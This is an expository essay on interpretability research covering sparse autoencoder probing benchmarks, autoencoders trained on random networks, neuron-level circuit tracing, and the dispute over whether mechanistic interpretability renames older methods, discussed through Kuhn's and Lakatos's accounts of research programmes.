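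"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" uses 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or a headline ran on the front page. For each task, it picks the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder features whose average activations differ most between the two classes, much like the Probeless ranking, and trains a classifier on them. It compares these classifiers with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, applied to the activations of Gemma-2-9B.

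The study measured what a practitioner would gain from adding autoencoder probes to the available methods. For each task, the practitioner tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and scores it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average accuracy fell slightly. Autoencoder probes also gave no average advantage when the training set was cut to as few as two examples or when one class was made rare. Validation data are unreliable when training labels are wrong, so for that case the study compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, and the autoencoder probe did no better.

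Probes on features also tended to do worse when the test data differed in kind from the training data. One feature identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. Translating the test sentences into French lowered the score to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all, although its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not specify a language.

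Anthropic researchers earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak comparison can produce such a result. When every probe used only the last token, autoencoder probes won 2.2% of the time. This rose to 19.6% when they could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text while ordinary probes still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% once ordinary probes could also combine information across the text.

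Better autoencoders may change the result, but there was little sign of this by 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer ones were not significantly better for probing. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, their informal summary, notes that the newer designs reconstructed activations more accurately, so reconstruction accuracy may be a poor guide to usefulness.

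At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 on a safety task. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests and tested them on new jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Probes on autoencoder features did worse than linear probes on the activations. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* reports that the linear probes were nearly perfect, which left the autoencoder probes almost no room to do better. The team announced that it was giving basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority "for the moment". Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda also worked on the 113-task study, so the two results are not fully independent.

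### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps in 2018 by randomizing a network's weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did the same for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on the trained models and on several random versions. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and another kept only the trained word vectors at the input and output. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

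They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had a language model describe them, and tested whether the descriptions identified the tokens on which each feature was active. In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as those from trained models, while the control was near chance. For the larger models, the scores alone could not be used to tell trained models from random ones.

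A random network can produce such features because each word enters as the same vector every time, and random layers transform that vector without erasing it. An autoencoder can then find a direction that is active on "rabbit", and the description "the word rabbit" will predict its activation very well. The description is correct, but the feature reflects the input rather than anything the network learned.

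Heap and colleagues found one measure that did distinguish trained models from random ones. They computed how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

The result undermines the description score as evidence that a feature took part in learned computation. It doesn't show that features from trained models are meaningless. The gap between trained and random models was clearer in the smallest ones, and Bricken and colleagues had also found that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. The result also doesn't apply to evidence from interventions, such as making a model write Arabic.

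### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that these negative results mostly come from testing sparse autoencoders on the wrong kind of task. Detecting basketball players, or making a model mention a bridge, starts from a concept that the researcher already has. In their view, sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, including familiar ones that the researcher didn't know were relevant. A researcher may know what surprise is, for example, without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks.

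Their main example comes from Movva and colleagues, who trained an autoencoder on representations of news headlines, selected the features that best predicted readers' engagement, and had a language model name them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly, using topic models, or selecting from the original representations. Their other example is Lindsey and colleagues' study of how a language model writes a couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. Interventions supported the view that the model was planning its rhyme. Few researchers would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at the end of the first line.

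Discovery also doesn't require reliable features. A feature that misses half of all headlines about protests is a bad detector, but it can still lead researchers to a hypothesis about protests. They can then label the headlines directly and test the hypothesis without the feature.

The distinction is persuasive, but some of the evidence doesn't fit it neatly. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a study in which, when labelled data were scarce, switching off autoencoder features worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code, which is a known concept. They also report two discoveries of their own. One feature appeared to respond to ungrammatical text, and where it disagreed with the labels of a well-known grammar dataset, the labels were often wrong. Another showed that machine texts ended in a full stop more often than human texts in a dataset for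 telling the two apart. Ordinary logistic regression also revealed both problems.

Kantamneni and colleagues count this against autoencoders, because a simpler tool gave the same answer. But they noticed both problems by looking at the autoencoder features, and tried logistic regression afterwards, when they knew what to look for. A fair test of discovery would give each tool to people who don't know the answer and compare what they find. The headline study comes closest to this, and Movva, who led it, is also a lead author of the paper that defends the method.

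Most of this evidence favors the older methods for a concept that someone can define with examples, because they need less compute and detect the concept more accurately. Sparse autoencoders improve on them by producing a long list of candidate concepts without being given any. A concept vector cannot do this, and ACE did it in 2019 only for image patches, one class at a time. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* accepts that the probing results matter little to someone who wanted only such a list, but adds that this makes autoencoders much less useful for practical tasks.

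### Neurons as the baseline

Neurons also provide a list of candidates without labels, and they require no extra training. Researchers moved away from them because so many are polysemantic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether that move was necessary for tracing circuits. Arora and Wu also led AxBench.

They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and incomplete sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", for which the model should prefer "have" to "has". Lakretz and colleagues had used the same kind of sentence on an LSTM. To test a proposed circuit C, they held everything outside it at its mean activation and computed

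faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component at its mean. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0.5 with everything at its mean and 3.65 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 3.15/3.5, or 0.9. They also held the circuit itself at its mean, which should destroy the preference.

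Neurons did poorly in earlier comparisons partly because researchers used the entries of each feed-forward layer's output vector. There is as little reason to expect meaning in these as in the BERT entries that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied. Switching to the units that pass through the non-linear step, which Gurnee and colleagues had used in 2023, made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better estimate of each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness.

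Arora and colleagues also repeated a study that Lindsey and colleagues had done with learned features. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The tracing method picked out 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups in the earlier study. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states. Rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

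The match between the groups is weaker evidence than the interventions, because the researchers knew the earlier result when they picked 23 neurons out of 257. The agreement test measures how many neurons a circuit needs, but even a small circuit can consist of neurons that each do several unrelated things. Peng and colleagues argue that descriptions fit autoencoder features much better than they fit neurons. Arora and colleagues did not make that comparison, and they admit that their circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

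By 2025, Google DeepMind was cutting back its basic work on autoencoders, Anthropic was tracing circuits through the features of cross-layer transcoders, and researchers at OpenAI were training language models with most weights set to zero so that their circuits would be simpler from the start. Arora and colleagues note that Anthropic's paper on its tracing method did not report how the method performs with neurons in place of learned features. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much Anthropic's findings depended on the features.

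## The charge of repackaging and the replies

The missing comparison with neurons is one example of a wider complaint that researchers who call their work mechanistic interpretability neglect older methods and present similar ones as new. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes the dispute in detail and shows that researchers use "mechanistic" in four ways, so two people can disagree about whether the field is new because they mean different fields.

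### Four meanings of one word

In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research finds the causal steps inside a network that turn an input into an output. The broad technical sense covers any description of a network's activations or weights. In the narrow cultural sense, work is mechanistic if it comes from the community that grew up around the circuits articles. The broad cultural sense takes in all interpretability research, especially on language models. Applied to some earlier cases, the definitions give different answers:

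| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency maps | No | No | No |
| Alain and Bengio's linear probes | No | Yes | No |
| The number units of Lakretz and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Olah's team on curve detectors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same community's autoencoder features, labelled but not tested by intervention | No | Yes | Yes |

The 2019 study of number units meets the narrow technical definition of mechanistic interpretability, so by that definition the field is older than its name. The narrow cultural definition requires membership in the mechanistic interpretability community, so no work from before that community existed can qualify.

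Some researchers want a stricter technical definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. This would exclude the 2022 discovery of induction heads, one of the community's best-known results. Given the text "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" because some attention heads look for an earlier "A" and others attend to the token that followed it. To satisfy the stricter definition, researchers would also have to explain how the model recognizes the repeating pattern and how it turns the heads' output into a prediction.

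Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in the circuits articles. In posts from 2024 that Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint, he explained that he wanted to separate his work from saliency maps, which many of his colleagues at Google distrusted. One senior colleague had told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah's goal was to understand how a network's weights map to algorithms. He added that the term has since come to cover a variety of other things.

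The first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability came in 2021, after members of the circuits team had moved to Anthropic. They compared their work to a programmer's attempt to recover readable source code from a compiled program. By 2024, organizers of a workshop on the subject were describing its methods as the study of weights and activations, which also covers a great deal of older research.

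### Two communities and one method

Language researchers were publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and in 2020 the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) added an interpretability track. Many machine learning researchers paid little attention to language at the time. Saphra found that, among papers at a leading machine learning conference in 2020, over three times as many cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Olah was writing for people who thought of interpretability as saliency maps for images.

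The circuits team switched to language models in 2021, and many newcomers followed. They often came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning. They joined because they believed that advanced AI threatened human survival and that understanding it might help. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing, in case the findings sped up dangerous capabilities. Many language researchers therefore didn't know the new community existed, while the reading lists in popular guides for newcomers often began with work from 2021 or 2022.

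Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that in language research, unlike in vision research, the newcomers' goals and methods directly continued existing work. The clearest precedent they give is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a network into another. For example, a model might give "she" a probability of 0.8 after a sentence about a nurse and 0.2 after the same sentence about a man. If copying one unit's activation from the second run into the first lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.5, the change accounts for half the difference between the runs. This change is the indirect effect that Mueller and colleagues describe, with the replacement value taken from another input.

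Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, wrote a popular guide to the field in 2022 that credited activation patching to a paper from the same year on locating and editing facts in a language model. In 2020, Vig and colleagues had already used the technique to study gender bias, and Geiger and colleagues had used it on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, co-wrote both the gender bias study and the 2022 paper, so Nanda did credit language researchers, but for a later use of the method.

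Other precedents are looser:

- Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from a language model in 2022, a year before the paper on "activation addition" from the safety community. Both drew on the older practice of adding and subtracting word vectors.
- In 2019, several groups linked individual attention heads to syntax, some of them by removing heads. The work on induction heads went further by explaining how pairs of heads interact.
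- Language researchers were checking probes with interventions by 2018, a check that others later had to recommend for sparse autoencoders.

The complaints Saphra and Wiegreffe collect come from social media, and most are a sentence or two long. Jacob Andreas, who co-wrote the paper describing neurons with logical formulas, joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Belinkov called a 2023 paper on reading and controlling a model's representations important, but objected that it failed to engage with about five years of research. Shauli Ravfogel, a co-author of *Amnesic Probing*, wrote of another project that many of its claims had appeared elsewhere, apart from "the autoencoder bit", which he suspected was unnecessary.

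Such short posts show that experienced researchers found the work familiar, but seldom show exactly what it repeated. At least one was partly unfair. An anonymous user complained in 2023 that Anthropic should ground its work in compressed sensing, although Elhage and colleagues had credited that field in *Toy Models of Superposition* the year before.

### Reinventing, reframing and renaming

Stephen Casper of MIT made a more specific accusation in a 2023 series of posts for interpretability researchers in AI safety. He wrote that these researchers had reinvented, reframed or renamed several existing lines of research, and that senior people often advised juniors not to spend much time reading the literature. Of the 21 subsections in a survey he had co-written, only one was about circuits, and safety researchers had done a significant part of the work in only four.

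Casper's longest example is "polysemanticity" and "superposition". Researchers had studied "entangled" representations, in which individual neurons mix several properties, since at least 2012. In 2016 Arora and colleagues described words with several senses as "polysemous" and their vectors as being in "superposition". Casper accepts that Olah's team knew of the work on entanglement and that Elhage and colleagues discussed it much more fully in 2022. But he objects that the new vocabulary split researchers into groups that worked on the same problem without learning from one another.

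However, superposition differs from entanglement because it requires more features than units. Two units that store stripes as their sum and roundness as their difference are entangled, but a rotation puts each property back on its own unit. No rotation can do this for three features on two units. Casper also cites an earlier source for superposition, a 1989 paper by Thorpe on distributed coding. But none of the works he lists, as he describes them, trained small networks to find out when superposition arises, as Elhage and colleagues did.

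One commenter similarly objected that Casper had not produced an older paper on entanglement that made the same arguments and ran similar experiments, and that with hindsight a critic can find a precursor to almost any work. The commenter also thought it normal for two groups to study one idea under different names, since the names can bring out different interpretations. Another commenter defended reinvention itself, arguing that people don't see all the consequences of what they already know and that a new framing can help. Casper agreed that reframing can be useful but doubted that it had been in this case. He said that the terminology had confused and limited him.

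Casper's other examples vary in strength. Contrast-consistent search, a 2022 method, trains a classifier on a model's activations using pairs of opposite statements instead of human labels. Casper would call this contrastive probing, and he notes that the paper's related-work section doesn't discuss earlier probes. The method is a good example of renaming, though he describes his objections to the name as nitpicks.

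Casper also compares circuit analysis to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to fit a specification, because a hypothesis about a circuit is a sort of program. Olah's Python script for curve detectors is literally one. But Casper mainly complains that circuits researchers ignore the methods of program synthesis and write their programs by hand, which is closer to neglect than to reinvention. One commenter thought it "far too strong" to call this reinventing or renaming.

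The most instructive exchange was about causal scrubbing, a way to test a hypothesis about a network by replacing the activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. A commenter suggested that it duplicated work by Geiger and colleagues on causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a more detailed one. A member of the causal scrubbing team replied that the team knew this work well and considered its own importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it in the forum post and planned to correct this in the paper.

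### Citation, method and findings

Critics often run together three charges that need different evidence.

| Charge | Evidence it needs | A well-supported case |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to cite | An earlier work that bears on the new claims and is missing from the references | The forum post on causal scrubbing |
| Same method | The same operation on the same kind of data, whatever the names | Activation patching in 2020 and 2022 |
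| Same findings | The same claim about comparable networks, with evidence at least as good | Units with several unrelated meanings, found in image classifiers by 2016 and again in 2017 |

A work can reuse earlier methods, repeat earlier findings or fail to cite earlier work without doing all three. The causal scrubbing team admitted to a missing citation but denied that the methods were the same. Cunningham and colleagues called their task for sparse autoencoders equivalent to sparse dictionary learning and cited the earlier work. Ravfogel complains about findings and citation but allows that the autoencoder might be new.

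*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) reports that Geiger and colleagues have described several methods of mechanistic interpretability in terms of causal abstraction. This common mathematical language makes it easier to decide whether two methods are the same, but methods that share a description can still differ. For example, zeroing a unit and patching it can give quite different results, even though both are interventions on one variable.

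A missing citation can also affect the results, because researchers who overlook an older method won't use it as a baseline. Belinkov's criticism of the 2023 paper mentioned improved baselines as well as precedents. AxBench later showed how much baselines can matter, when a simple difference of averages beat autoencoder features at both detection and steering.

### The case for a new field

Olah's explanation of why he coined the term is a good reply to the suspicion that he was rebranding language research, because in 2020 he was writing about image classifiers for people who distrusted saliency maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe grant that the approach was "crucial and novel within computer vision". They may concede too much, because the main novelty in vision was tracing weights from layer to layer rather than studying units or directions.

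Nanda's guide instead sets no strict technical boundary and describes mechanistic interpretability as a field that "feels distinct" in its culture, research taste and standards of evidence. These differences may be real and can influence which problems people choose, but they can't show that a method is new. They also led to an odd classification, in which the guide counts activation patching as mechanistic but excludes the 2022 paper that Nanda said it came from.

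The original contrast with saliency maps has since blurred. Patching every unit separately requires a great many runs, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, using

m(z₂) − m(z₁) ≈ (z₂ − z₁) · ∂m/∂z

Here m is the output being measured, and z₁ and z₂ are the activations in the two runs. If m rises by 0.3 for each unit of activation, and patching would lower the activation by 2, the estimated change is −0.6. This method, called attribution patching, uses the same kind of gradient as saliency maps, but applies it inside the network. TCAV is based on the same calculation, but uses a concept vector instead of the difference between two runs.

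Other defences rest on what the field studies and hopes to achieve:

- **Whole algorithms.** Probes and concept vectors test for one property at a time, while the 2021 definition aims to recover the complete computation. This is a genuine difference of aim, although even the account of induction heads covers only part of a computation.
- **Weights.** Tracing weights sets the circuits articles apart from most earlier work, but not from the study of number units, and much later work on sparse autoencoders concerns activations.
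- **Superposition.** The hypothesis gave researchers a reason to stop interpreting single units and a method for replacing them. It had less influence on the original circuits articles, which mostly studied units.

### Paradigms and waves

Whether these differences amount to a new research program depends on what counts as one. Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific change centres on the paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. During "normal science", researchers use the paradigm to solve puzzles. The puzzles they cannot solve accumulate as anomalies, a crisis follows, and the field may move to a paradigm that handles them better.

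In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues applied Kuhn's idea of a paradigm to interpretability. They thought the field didn't have one yet, because researchers couldn't agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge the results. Some wanted to use benchmarks and others user studies. Olah's team proposed the standards of natural science, under which a claim about a network must be refutable by experiment. In 2024, an essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the Anthropic series that followed the *Distill* articles, still treated interpretability as pre-paradigmatic.

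*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a 2025 post based on a talk at Google DeepMind, argues instead that the field has always had a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of how networks of simple units can represent things. That paradigm already included distributed representations and sparse coding. Neuroscientists had long searched for the stimuli that most excite a cell, and they had disabled parts of the brain to see what changed.

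Within this paradigm, the author describes two "waves". During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, showing that a network contained interpretable structure was enough to count as a contribution. This wave includes the work of Zeiler and Fergus, Karpathy's LSTM units, and the circuits articles. The author considers the articles' claims about features and circuits a reapplication of old ideas. Polysemantic units then caused a crisis, although neuroscientists had studied similar cells for decades under the name "mixed selectivity". The second wave began in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition* and adopted sparse dictionary learning.

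If this history is right, the important break came in 2022, two years after the supposed founding of the field. That timing supports both critics who see the circuits articles as a continuation of earlier research and defenders who say that superposition changed what researchers did. However, the standards for a contribution, which Kuhn's account treats as part of a paradigm, changed less in 2022. Second-wave papers still often counted as contributions because they showed that a network contained interpretable structure, now in learned directions.

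The author thinks the second wave is now in crisis too. Researchers lack a satisfactory definition of a feature, larger autoencoders split features into narrower ones, and results on practical tasks are mixed. In the author's view, negative results from Google DeepMind finally brought on the crisis. The author's team is developing a possible successor called parameter decomposition. It writes a network's weights as a sum of components, each ideally responsible for one mechanism, and looks for a set in which any given input needs only a few of them. One commenter doubted that this was a new paradigm and rewrote part of the argument with "activation" in place of "parameter" to show how little had to change.

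Another commenter, with a background in neuroscience, questioned the historical claim, arguing that ablation is weak evidence of descent from neuroscience because almost every science raises or lowers something to see what happens. The commenter added that many of the borrowed ideas date from a period when psychology, neuroscience and AI were much less separate. The author accepted that the choice of parent field is subjective and that mechanistic interpretability, if treated as a branch of machine learning, could fairly be called pre-paradigmatic. Kuhn's scheme is therefore a poor test of originality here, because the result depends on which parent field is chosen.

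### The hard core and what surrounds it

Imre Lakatos offers a more definite test. In his account, a research programme has a "hard core" of assumptions that its members don't give up and a "protective belt" of hypotheses that they can change. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) describes how researchers respond to a failed prediction by revising the belt instead of the core. The reason is partly logical. If a core theory T and an extra assumption A together predict O, and O turns out to be false, then at least one of T and A is false, but the experiment doesn't show which.

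Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, apply Lakatos's ideas about research programmes to neural networks as models of the brain. In their example, when planets strayed from their predicted orbits, astronomers kept Newton's laws and looked for other causes, such as an unseen planet. Such a move is "progressive" if it leads to new predictions and some prove correct. A programme "degenerates" when it stops producing new theory and keeps confirming much the same ideas.

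The response to polysemantic units fits this pattern. The claim that features are directions, combined with the assumption that each feature has its own unit, predicts units with one meaning each. When many units turned out to have several, researchers kept the claim, dropped the assumption and added superposition to the protective belt. The revised theory predicts that a layer contains meaningful directions that match no single unit, and Gorton's extra curve detectors are modest evidence for this. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that a year of new autoencoder designs brought no significant improvement in probing, which looks more like repairing the belt than making a successful new prediction.

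A separate programme should also have a different core. The claim that features are directions is a poor candidate, although *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) calls it the most prominent proposal for unifying the field's methods. In the paper's formal version, a layer's activations h are a sum of vectors, one for each concept Cᵢ present:

h = emb(C₁) + emb(C₂) + … + emb(Cₙ)

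On this view, a difference of averages and an autoencoder feature can both be estimates of the same emb(C). Kim and colleagues, and Fong and Vedaldi, were already working with directions for concepts in 2017 and 2018. Not all researchers protect the claim as Lakatos would expect. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) raises the question of whether linear features are only a product of network design, and notes that polysemantic units can also arise through redundancy.

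*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a better candidate, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms inside networks that generalize well. The paper holds that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the conjecture is false. TCAV doesn't depend on it, because a doctor can test whether a network responds to aneurysms even if nobody could ever follow the rest of the computation. This assumption therefore separates the circuits project from concept vectors and probes, though not from Lakretz and colleagues, who made it about one grammatical task.

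Some researchers in the field no longer work from that commitment. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the Google DeepMind team's later strategy, Nanda's group moved from reverse engineering for its own sake to tasks that stand in for concrete safety problems, using simple tools such as steering where they work. A group that judges methods by their usefulness has little reason to prefer an autoencoder to a probe. Casper had asked for a similar approach on the podcast AXRP (2023), where he said that interpretability needed a mix of basic science and engineering.

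### One field or two

Recent surveys draw the boundary of mechanistic interpretability in different places. Barez and colleagues include explaining trained models, studying how mechanisms develop during training, and designing networks that are easier to understand. Probes and network dissection would fit easily into the first category. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* instead separates the field from "classical (pre-Mechanistic)" interpretability, and lists Leavitt and Morcos among the guides to the older kind. This placement is awkward because Leavitt and Morcos asked for falsifiable claims and causal tests, as mechanistic researchers also do.

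Philosophers have taken an interest in the definition too. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, define the field by its aim, which is to explain how trained networks work by uncovering their mechanisms. This definition doesn't mention community, and the 2019 work on number units would meet it. They also want philosophers to help examine the field's assumptions. This is weak evidence of a crisis in Kuhn's sense. He considered a turn to philosophy a symptom of crisis, but young fields often lack settled concepts as well.

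Researchers from the two sides now work together, although their definitions have converged less. Geiger and Nanda were both co-authors of the 2023 study of sentiment directions. Belinkov, who had criticized newcomers for ignoring earlier work, co-wrote a 2024 paper that traced circuits through autoencoder features with David Bau, one of the researchers behind network dissection. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Casper and Martin Wattenberg, who helped develop concept activation vectors. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) mentions a meeting of academic and industry researchers that Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company, jointly organized.

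Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the mechanistic label attracts students and grants, which gives language researchers an incentive beyond shared interests to adopt it, whatever their methods. They worry that a common name can hide a continuing division, in which researchers duplicate one another's work. When they wrote, mechanistic researchers had begun to publish at general machine learning conferences but still largely avoided the specialized language venues, as Nanda himself acknowledged. Language researchers made more use of linguistics and formal language theory.

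By 2025 the separation was less sharp but still visible. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes overlapping communities that often share methods and terms, but reports that academics have not broadly adopted the word "mechanistic". The history in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* leaves out network dissection, concept activation vectors and the ranking of neurons in language networks. A commenter asked why it ignored explainable AI outside the author's own circle, where researchers had already discussed many of the same problems.
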